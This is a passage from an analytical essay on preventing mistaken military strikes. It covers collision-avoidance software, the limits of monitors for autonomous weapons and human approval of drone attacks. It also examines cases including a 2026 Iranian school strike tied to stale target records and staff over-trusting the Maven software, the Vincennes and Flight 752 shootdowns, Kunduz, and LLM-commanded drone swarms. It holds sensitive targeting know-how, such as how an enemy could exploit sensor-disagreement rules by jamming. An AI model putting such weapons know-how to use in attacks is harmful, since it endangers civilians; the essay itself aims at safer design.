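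Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, specifies that the system should wait to take control until it must do so to prevent a collision. Pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon stop trusting a system that kept interrupting their attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot it saved was diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and it pulled him out a fraction of a second before impact. Pilots can also override the system.

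The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A later count in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that two of the pilots had passed out from the force of a turn and regained consciousness while the software was pulling the jet up. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes.

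These counts come from the Air Force, the manufacturer and the press, and they do not include needless interventions by the system. Still, the evidence that the system works is good, because it is fairly easy to judge whether a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would have crashed.

### Why a monitor cannot tell who is a civilian

The ground-collision system's task is easy because surveyors can measure a mountain's height in advance, and that height doesn't change from day to day. The safe response is also clear, because the aircraft should almost always pull up to avoid a crash.

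Whether a person is a civilian depends partly on what they are doing and why. In one Afghan case that CNA describes, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter just after a firefight. No sensor directly measures the difference between a civilian and a fighter. A monitor would have to infer it from pictures and behaviour, so it would need another recognition program as complex as the one it checks. The two programs might make the same mistakes.

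A monitor can reliably check simpler facts related to the question. It can block an attack inside a no-strike circle, after a set time, or on a position recorded more than two minutes earlier. These checks would protect a farmer who lives inside the circle but not one walking home outside it.

The safe response is also less clear for weapons. A drone hunting a launcher should hold fire, since the launcher will probably appear again, but an air-defence battery that holds fire may let a missile hit a city.

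### How much harm is possible before someone can step in

Scharre argues that armed forces should judge an autonomous weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do after failing and before a person can correct it. This depends on its explosive power and choice of targets, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long the correction takes. He compares four weapons that attack radars and might all use the same seeker:

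| Weapon | Time in the air | What happens if the seeker picks wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong hit at most; the operator can stop firing more |
| Harpy, a munition that searches a wide area | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong hit at most, but more chances to make it; operators may be unable to recall those already flying |
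| Drone that asks a person before each attack (hypothetical) | Long enough to search a wide area | The person can refuse, or stop after one wrong hit |
| Drone that attacks without asking (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong hits until it runs out of missiles |

Scharre then adds up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use, because they share the same flaws. He therefore thinks a fleet could be too dangerous even if each weapon fails less often than a person would.

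This is a good basis for design because it does not rely on a failure rate that testers cannot measure. A buyer who does not know whether a drone fails once in 10,000 flights or once in a million can still count the missiles it carries. But a rule based only on the worst case would forbid nearly every powerful weapon, so the buyer still needs a rough idea of how likely the failure is.

The main objection is that tight limits can defeat the weapon's purpose. Forces use the Harpy because they don't know exactly where the enemy's radars are, and a Harpy that could search for only three minutes would be little better than a slow HARM. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may also react faster and keep working when an enemy has cut communications.

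His third weapon partly answers this objection. A drone can search a wide area for hours and still send a picture of each target over a fairly weak radio link for a person to approve before it attacks. The force gives up only the freedom to attack without permission. The objection remains strong mainly where the enemy can jam even that link, or where there is no time to get approval.

Some evidence also suggests that forces can show restraint without making their missions less effective. Starting in 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned its operations with more attention to civilians, for instance by studying normal daily life in an area first. CNA found that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Because these changes were to how people planned, they do not show how much a shorter search would reduce a munition's effectiveness.

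Commanders can also set different limits in different places. A munition targeting warships far from shipping lanes can reasonably search for hours, while over a city the same munition might be limited to three minutes and one approved street. If it is useless under those limits, the commander needs a different weapon. Several proposals for new law on autonomous weapons would make limits on area and time compulsory, but commanders can adopt these limits without waiting for a treaty.

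## Keeping target records correct: the Minab school strike

A no-strike circle protects a school only if somebody has recorded that the building is a school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years, but US target records still listed it as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that reports to the supreme leader. The missiles appear to have hit the building their operators meant to hit, and nothing published suggests that they missed.

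### Where target records come from

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of places that US forces might one day attack. Each place has a "basic encyclopedia" number and a particular agency responsible for keeping its information current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Someone familiar with the process told the newspaper that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command was probably responsible for the Minab site. An analyst who finds a wrong entry has to know who is responsible for it to report the error.

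The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its content by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, and that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

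The no-strike list is separate from the target database. If a school is missing from the list and is still listed in the database as a naval building, a planner who checks both will see a lawful target. Wes Bryant, who began assessing civilian harm for the Pentagon in 2024, says in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date.

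### How a naval building became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2017 at the latest, walls separated the two and the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school also had a website and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

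The fullest account of what US officials knew is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that in 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had actually identified the building as a school, which should be enough to stop a strike without the follow-up that a note about, say, a new wall would require. Either way, the note never reached the people who developed targets.

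Others reviewed the building after that, according to The Decoder, but nobody corrected the database. The targeting staff's satellite imagery was seven years old and did not show the school, according to New York Times reporting cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is puzzling, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and football pitch visible in the commercial image from 2018. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), however, reports that CNN's sources said the data on the base was more than ten years old. New pictures would probably have revealed the school if the staff's were that old. If the staff's pictures already showed the walls, someone also needed to compare them with earlier ones and ask what had changed.

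The compound kept changing after 2019. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that another part of it became a public clinic, which opened in 2025 behind its own walls, and that the attack hit the clinic too. A single correction to the target record in 2019 might have protected the school but would not have protected the clinic.

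### Into Maven and through the reviews

The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the base was a "deliberate target," which planners select in advance. In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.

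Maven had the Minab site under its old classification and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a deliberate target, and reviewers check it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice something odd, they can have a computer-vision program compare satellite images from different dates. It is not publicly known whether anyone requested this for Minab, and it is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the process.

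The targeting system flagged records that analysts needed to verify again, and a senior officer had to approve any flagged target before it could join the strike list, according to a Bulgarian summary of CNN's reporting, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. Two of CNN's sources said commanders set these alerts aside for "expediency". Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last. That order makes sense for hitting the intended object, because launchers can move, but a fixed site's record can also become outdated when different people start using the building.

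Some early accounts differ from this one. One person told The Washington Post in March that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The Pentagon's report might explain the discrepancy, but Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

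### The strike and the number of dead

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and the school called parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45, but one father says he arrived around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the strike began. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The father heard three or four explosions, and the Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school.

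Reported death tolls differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) gives one version of the Iranian state media's figures, and *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data* (The Times of Israel) gives the Iranian ambassador's.

| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children | Reported by |
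|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | Associated Press |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Iranian state media | At least 175 | "Many" | The Washington Post |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Not given | 150 students | The Times of Israel |

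Airwars' count is the best supported because its researchers spent months establishing the names of 157 people killed. The dead included 34 adults, among them 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. The version with 168 children is probably wrong because it allows for only 14 adults, fewer than the 34 Airwars identified. The figure of 168 is plausible as a total death toll, and someone may have mistaken it for the number of children.

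The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Eight munitions experts who watched a video for The Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk striking a building near the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump has suggested Iran might have carried out the strike, and his government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

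What happened inside the US military is less certain. The 2019 note, the ignored alerts and the reliance on Maven are known only from anonymous officials. Several news organisations were told about the note and the outdated records, so those parts are fairly well supported, though the organisations may share sources. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes mainly from Bloomberg.

### People or software

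On 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that humans, not AI, were to blame. His sources included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said analysts had overlooked subtle changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than people can. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily use the Maven functions that run on Claude, Anthropic's large language model.

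Six months later, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

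The two accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and some of their colleagues then relied on the software to detect the error, which Palantir says it was not meant to do. Such a false belief is dangerous because staff may skip a check they think a machine is doing. Albergotti is probably right that a program could have found the school, but only if somebody had set it to look for schools. A program that only ranks targets by their existing labels will rank a mislabelled school with the rest.

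Staff expected Maven to flag old records, which is odd if alerts already existed. The alerts may not have appeared on the screens staff used, or only commanders may have seen them. None of the published accounts settles this. A buyer can test for the problem by entering an outdated record and checking whether the warning appears on the screen where an officer approves the strike.

### The civilian-harm teams

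After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such mistakes. Bowman and colleagues write that before a strike, these teams checked with commanders that targets were military sites, helped compile no-strike lists, reported where many civilians were likely to be, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. Unlike the rest of the targeting staff, such a team starts by looking for civilians rather than the enemy.

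About 200 people once did this work across the US military, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts. Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped his office's work on updating the no-strike lists.

Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The review had become routine but had never been mandatory, so planners could skip it.

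Invented figures can illustrate what the cut meant for an attack on this scale. If a basic search for civilians takes 15 minutes per target, 1,000 targets take 250 hours. Ten people could finish in about three long days, while one person working 40 hours a week would need more than six weeks.

A full team might not have saved the school. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. The record had been wrong throughout the years when the teams were at full strength, and the no-strike list was out of date before Hegseth arrived. But a team that maps civilian life around a naval base has a good chance of finding a school with its own website. If planners had still wanted to attack the base next door, the review could also have protected the children by leading them to strike at night.

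Laurie Blank, who served as a special counsel at the Pentagon under Biden, told Bloomberg that a rush is harder to excuse when the targets are pre-planned and the attacker chooses when to start. The Minab site was a fixed building, and Washington chose the campaign's opening day. Commanders who say that war left no time for another review would therefore have a weaker case than an air-defence crew with a minute to decide.

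### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Faulty records led to a similar mistake long before Maven existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and sold arms.

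George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to a committee of the House of Representatives that July. CIA officers had a street address for the arms agency's headquarters but no coordinates. They estimated its position from the way buildings were numbered on nearby streets, a method far too rough for aiming a bomb. The real headquarters was a few hundred metres away. The military then checked the coordinates against its databases, which should have shown an embassy there but still had the embassy's address from before it moved in 1996. American diplomats knew the new building, but nobody involved in choosing the target had asked them. One intelligence officer told colleagues he doubted that the building was the arms agency, but the attack went ahead. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

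In Belgrade the planners had the wrong coordinates for the building they wanted to hit, whereas at Minab they apparently had the right coordinates for a building whose use had changed. In both cases, someone in the US government had information that could have prevented the strike, but the official databases did not contain it. All the checks that used those databases could therefore fail together (a common-cause failure). The CIA made its error in 1999 without having to rush through a thousand targets in a few days, so more time alone would not have reliably prevented the Minab strike either.

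### Keeping the records correct

A small share of stale records can produce several wrong targets in a large attack. If planners prepare 1,000 targets and 0.5% of the records describe a military site that has since become civilian, five targets are wrong. A reviewer with fresh, independent evidence who catches 80% of such errors would still miss one.

```
wrong targets before review:               1,000 × 0.005  = 5
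after any number of checks
  against the same old record:                      still 5
after one check with fresh evidence:             5 × 0.2  = 1
after two independent checks:              5 × 0.2 × 0.2  = 0.2
```

Checking the target once against new evidence helps more here than ten approvals based on the old record. The last line holds only if the two checks are independent. For example, two reviewers who study the same new photograph may both miss a school that has no visible playground.

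Each record should show when somebody last observed the site, as well as when somebody last opened the file. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times. If a database treats every such review as an update, a record can look recent even though it is based on a picture taken years earlier. Separate dates for a target's position and its use would also help, since a building's coordinates can remain correct long after its tenants have left.

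An expiry rule then sets a maximum age for the evidence, after which the target comes off the strike list. The right limit depends on the place. A runway on a remote airbase may need a new picture once a year, while a building at the edge of a town may need one in the week of the strike. The workload is manageable. If 400 of the 1,000 records have expired and each new check takes half an hour, 20 analysts can finish in ten hours. Commanders can postpone strikes on any targets that analysts don't reach in time.

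At Minab, the system had something like an expiry rule, but senior officers could override it. Some exceptions are necessary, because an enemy may launch missiles from a place analysts have not checked for years. The rule would be harder to override if the officer had to approve each expired target separately and write down why it could not wait. In a planned first-day attack, officers would have a good reason for few of the targets.

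If the databases had been linked, the 2019 note would have appeared beside the target record. But a link can also spread mistakes, and an enemy who knows about it might try to insert false entries. Notes should therefore not change a record automatically, but they can put a hold on the target until a named analyst accepts the note or explains why it is wrong. The hold keeps the target off the list even if the DIA and Central Command each believe that the other is responsible.

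No-strike lists need the same care as target lists, including dates and an owner for each entry. Software should compare the two lists by location, because a school may have a different name in each. It also has to compare the outlines of whole sites, because a school inside a naval base's recorded boundary may be 200 metres from the point marking the base's centre. When somebody builds a wall through a compound, analysts should split its record in two and investigate both halves.

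New images won't reveal everything, so someone should also search for evidence that the target is civilian. This means reading local websites and business listings in the local language, looking at public maps, and asking people who know the town. Some targeting experts want software to do part of this by comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. An enemy could abuse this method by marking an arms depot as a school on a public map, so a person should look at each anomaly. Public maps are still worth checking, and they would probably have helped at Minab. The Washington Post found a play area there in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

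After the strike, Palantir gave Maven some of these functions. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new software can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published how many it caught or missed, or how often it raised false alarms. The software can only check databases it has access to, and Bloomberg does not report whether Palantir connected Maven to the system that held the 2019 note.

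The new checks may also encourage staff to rely on Maven more than some of them did before the war. Central Command could test how far this trust is justified by planting outdated records among real ones in an exercise and counting how many the software flags. The planted records could be, for example, 50 former barracks that are now schools or clinics. If the software flags 40, staff know they still have to find about one in five outdated records themselves. The contract should list the kinds of error the software checks for, so that users no longer have to guess.

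## Setting up equipment and reading its displays

Even when target records are correct, a mistaken strike can happen if a weapon points in the wrong direction or its crew misreads the screen. In four accidents between 1988 and 2020, the equipment mostly worked as designed, and people died because of a setting or a reading that somebody could have checked.

### A new battery in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller near the Afghan village of Sayyd Alma Kalay was working out the coordinates of a Taliban position for a B-52 bomber. When the battery in his handheld satellite navigation receiver ran out, he replaced it, not realising that the receiver always showed its own location after a restart. He passed those coordinates to the bomber. The 2,000-pound bomb hit a hill held by American soldiers and their Afghan allies, killing three Americans and about ten Afghans. A defence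 official gave this explanation to The Washington Post the following March. A controller who made the same mistake in a village would have directed the bomb at the villagers around him.

This default makes sense for navigation, because people who switch on a receiver usually want to know where they are. It becomes dangerous when the same screen can also show a target's position. The latitude of a target one kilometre north of the user differs from the user's by only about 0.009 degrees, and the digits don't show which of the two positions they give.

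A safer receiver would leave the target field empty after a restart and label the controller's own coordinates "own position". The software that sends the request should also compare the target with the controller's position and refuse to send the request if they match. This would have caught the error even if the controller had overlooked the label. Troops who are about to be overrun sometimes ask for fire on their own position, so they need a way to override the refusal, such as entering the coordinates a second time and confirming them by voice.

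### A launcher facing the wrong way in Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting a counterattack, it stationed mobile air-defence launchers around Tehran but kept the airport open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off for Kyiv at 06:12. The crew of one launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1, fired two missiles at the plane, and all 176 people on board died.

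Iran's investigators blamed a chain of errors that began with the launcher's radar. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it. Iran's preliminary report put the misalignment at 107 degrees, according to the German broadcaster DW, and its final report in March 2021 gave 105. An aircraft coming from the airport was southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of about 135 degrees. An error of 105 degrees would have shifted that bearing to 240 degrees, roughly southwest, making the airliner seem to come from the direction of Iraq.

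The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines the final report's version of events:

| Tehran time | What happened, according to Iran |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 metres and the misalignment begins |
| 06:07 | The crew switches the launcher from standby to operation |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner and classes it as a threat |
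| 06:14:19 | He reports it to his command, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile without approval |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |

The operator therefore waited 20 seconds for an answer. An Iranian general said that the operator had only ten seconds to decide, although the timetable shows 43 seconds between detection and firing. He was still under time pressure, because a cruise missile flying at 850 km/h would cross the launcher's range of about 12 kilometres in 51 seconds. The general also said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night, so the operator had reason to expect one.

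Canada, which lost 55 citizens on the flight, accepts part of this account. Its investigators thought the operator had probably mistaken the plane for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. They also knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that he fired without approval. But they could not confirm that he had tried to contact his command. They argued that if an overloaded network had blocked his message, other launchers should have had the same problem.

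They also doubted Iran's explanation of the misalignment. A launcher does not normally need realigning after driving 100 metres under its own power, although it might if its crew switched it off and moved it on a trailer. They did not believe that the crew had left the launcher on standby for over an hour while Iran's forces were on their highest alert.

The standby claim matters because four airliners left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39. If the radar was on, they would probably also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator's superiors should have noticed the error when he reported them. If it was off, Flight 752 may have been the first departing airliner he saw on the misaligned screen. The Government of Canada says the operator and his superiors very likely had several such exchanges even if the crew did move the launcher at 04:54. That follows only if the radar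 was on, and the report's missile experts said that a standby with the radar off would have made the error harder to find. Iran could settle whether the radar was on by releasing the launcher's recordings, but it has not given Canada access to them, and its accident investigation did not cover the military's conduct.

A misaligned radar shows a target in the wrong direction, but it does not make a climbing airliner's height or speed look like those of an incoming cruise missile. How precisely this launcher displayed altitude is not known. Its identification equipment may not have been able to identify the airliner as civilian, because Russian equipment of this kind can use a different radio band from civilian transponders. Iran's military had cleared Flight 752 to start its engines, but Iran has not shown that anyone told the launcher's crew.

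The launcher should have been unable to fire after a move or restart until the crew had checked its alignment against something with a known position, such as a landmark or an airliner on the civilian radar. Even a rough check would have revealed an error of 105 degrees.

The operator also needed to know whether his message had arrived. WGBH describes a command that never responded, while the final report describes a message that never reached command, and the operator would see no reply in either case. An automatic receipt would show him whether command was still considering the target or had never been told about it, though he should not treat the lack of a reply as permission either way.

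### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. But the US Navy's inquiry report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had recorded the airliner climbing steadily along its normal route.

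The airliner was probably labeled an F-14 because of a setting on an identification device. A sailor used the device to query the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The device did not follow aircraft automatically, so he had to keep moving the query area by hand. It briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only a civilian code, and the military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Another sailor then tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched.

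Those screens could not show altitude as it changed. Officers had to read it from small displays on their own consoles or rely on what others told them. The recorded altitudes differ widely from what some crew members later remembered:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude a crew member remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
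| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The sailor responsible for the air picture repeatedly told his superiors that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting it. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew disregarded correct information from a machine. When another officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, the captain only raised a hand in acknowledgement.

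The inquiry called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived. Someone who is sure that a fighter is attacking may reject or misread information that does not fit. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily explained it.

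A later explanation involves the aircraft's track number, the label a computer gives each contact. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. Its number then changed to 4131, the one another American ship, the USS Sides, had given it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but by then the computer had given that number to an American jet far away.

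Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up track 4474 and found an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before it was hit, yet the ship's report gave its speed as 445. The reused number would explain the higher figure well.

The change in track number explains the reported altitude less well. Track 4474 was at 11,900 feet when the operator called it up, and it disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, but some sailors remembered seeing 7,800 feet at the moment of firing. The ship's data showed the airliner at 7,800 feet only after the missiles had hit it, so some of them may have seen that altitude as the wreckage fell and later misremembered when they saw it. The inquiry's evidence establishes that the airliner was climbing and that its track number changed. It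 is plausible to infer that the captain acted on another aircraft's data, and stress may also have contributed.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the contact was heading straight for the ship and had ignored its radio warnings, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. The inquiry also found that American ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, so the lack of an answer was weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed.

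Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The data for this already existed:

```
altitude at 16 nautical miles:           11,230 feet
altitude at 10 nautical miles:           12,950 feet
time to fly 6 nautical miles at 380 knots:  about 57 seconds
climb:   1,720 feet in 57 seconds ≈ 1,800 feet a minute
```

The sailor was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which at that speed is about 6,300 feet a minute. An officer who sees only the latest altitude has to remember an earlier one to notice that the plane is climbing instead, but an upward arrow would have shown it at a glance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the inquiry would lead to changes in how cruisers displayed critical information about approaching targets. Developers could have asked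 crews about such displays during design, as *Machine Failing* recommends.

An officer should be able to select the approaching aircraft on the map and see its altitude, speed and trend beside it. An arrow would not have helped an officer who looked up the wrong number. If he had typed in 4474 after the computer reassigned it, the arrow might have pointed down and reinforced his mistake. The computer should also wait several hours before reusing a discarded number, and show the old number beside the new one for a few minutes after a change.

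### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had orders to attack a nearby government building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing, and a failed satellite link kept them from receiving information in flight, including the no-strike list.

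The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved the aircraft several miles from its normal orbit, where its aiming system was less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates of the government building, the system pointed to an empty field more than 300 metres from it. They then looked for a large building matching the description they had received by radio and chose the hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, gave this account that November, and the military published a fuller investigation the following April. MSF asked for an independent inquiry but did not get one, so the explanation comes from the force that carried out the attack.

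The same angular error shifts a sensor's aim more at longer range. For example, at hypothetical distances of four and ten kilometres, an error of 1.7 degrees shifts the aim by about 120 and 300 metres respectively. A crew can discover the error by pointing the sensor at a landmark with known coordinates, such as a bridge or a runway. They should repeat this check whenever they move to a very different orbit, since a check made close to the target is little evidence of accuracy from much farther away.

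The crew were right not to fire into the field, but the field should have made them doubt their information. The coordinates and the description were supposed to identify the same building but led to two different places. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the aiming system pointed to the correct building. The crew still trusted the description, so they missed a second chance to notice the mismatch.

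Shortly before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched. A program could have compared them with the list in less than a second. It could also have compared them with the coordinates in the original order and warned the crew that they were aiming at a different place. The attack lasted about half an hour, and MSF telephoned the American military during it. Nobody was shooting from the building, so the crew had time to stop and check the target.

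### Which rule would have stopped which accident

Some remedies suggested by one accident would probably also have helped in another. These judgements are least certain for the Vincennes.

| Rule | Afghanistan, 2001 | Kunduz | Flight 752 | Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alignment against a known object after a move or restart | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Never reset or keep a setting without telling the user | Yes | No | Probably, if the launcher lost its alignment when it moved | Perhaps, by preventing the F-14 label |
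| Refuse the user's own position as a target | Yes | No | No | No |
| Show whether altitude is rising or falling | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Stop when sources disagree | Perhaps, if the controller had checked a map | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |

Flight 655 might still have been shot down without the F-14 label. Crowe pointed out that the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would probably have acted in much the same way. A cautious label can therefore be as harmful as a wrong one. "Unidentified" alone would have reminded the captain that nobody knew what the aircraft was.

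A rule to stop when sources disagree covers the most cases, but holding fire is risky in air defence because the target may be a real missile. An enemy who learned of the rule could also create disagreements on purpose, for example by jamming one sensor. A commander therefore has to decide before a mission what the crew should do if the sources still disagree when time runs out. A ship's crew may reasonably fire over an empty sea, but a crew beside a busy airport should hold fire, because nearly everything that takes off there is civilian. Nine airliners had already left Tehran's airport that night, and no American missile came. Closing the airport would have protected passengers without adding to the operator's risk, and the Government of Canada counts Iran's failure to close it among the main causes of the disaster.

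The rule also needs a tolerance, because two sensors rarely give exactly the same position. Engineers should set it just above the error they normally measure. At Kunduz, the positions differed by several hundred metres, so the rule would have stopped the attack even with a generous tolerance.

A buyer can test all of these protections before a system enters service. Testers can remove a battery halfway through a target request, rotate a launcher's north reference, or give an old track number to a different aircraft, then record whether the system blocks the attack, warns the crew or carries on. They should include small errors, which are harder to notice than a radar that is off by 105 degrees. At a range of 12 kilometres, a three-degree error shifts a target's displayed position by about 630 metres, which could make an airliner appear to have left its approved route.

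## Turning human orders into machine actions

At Kunduz, the gunship's crew had the right coordinates but attacked a hospital that seemed to match the description they had heard over the radio. Armed forces now want to give groups of drones spoken orders, which a program would interpret. If the program misinterprets an order, a weapon can go to the wrong place even when the maps, sensors and target records are all correct.

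### From a sentence to machine commands

Ten years ago, the operator of a small drone gave it waypoints and pressed buttons, which left little to interpret. With a large language model, the operator can state a goal in ordinary words and leave the steps to the software. Speech recognition turns a spoken order into text. The model then identifies the task, divides it among the vehicles and writes commands in the format each vehicle accepts. A radio link carries the commands to the vehicles.

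Scout AI has demonstrated a system of this kind, called Fury. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) planned the mission and passed parts of it to models a tenth that size on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for an unarmed truck, and the software cleared one of them to detonate an explosive charge. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that Fury submits its plan for approval, then gives each vehicle its task in natural language and adjusts the plan during the mission. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but one success is little evidence of how often the software misreads an order.

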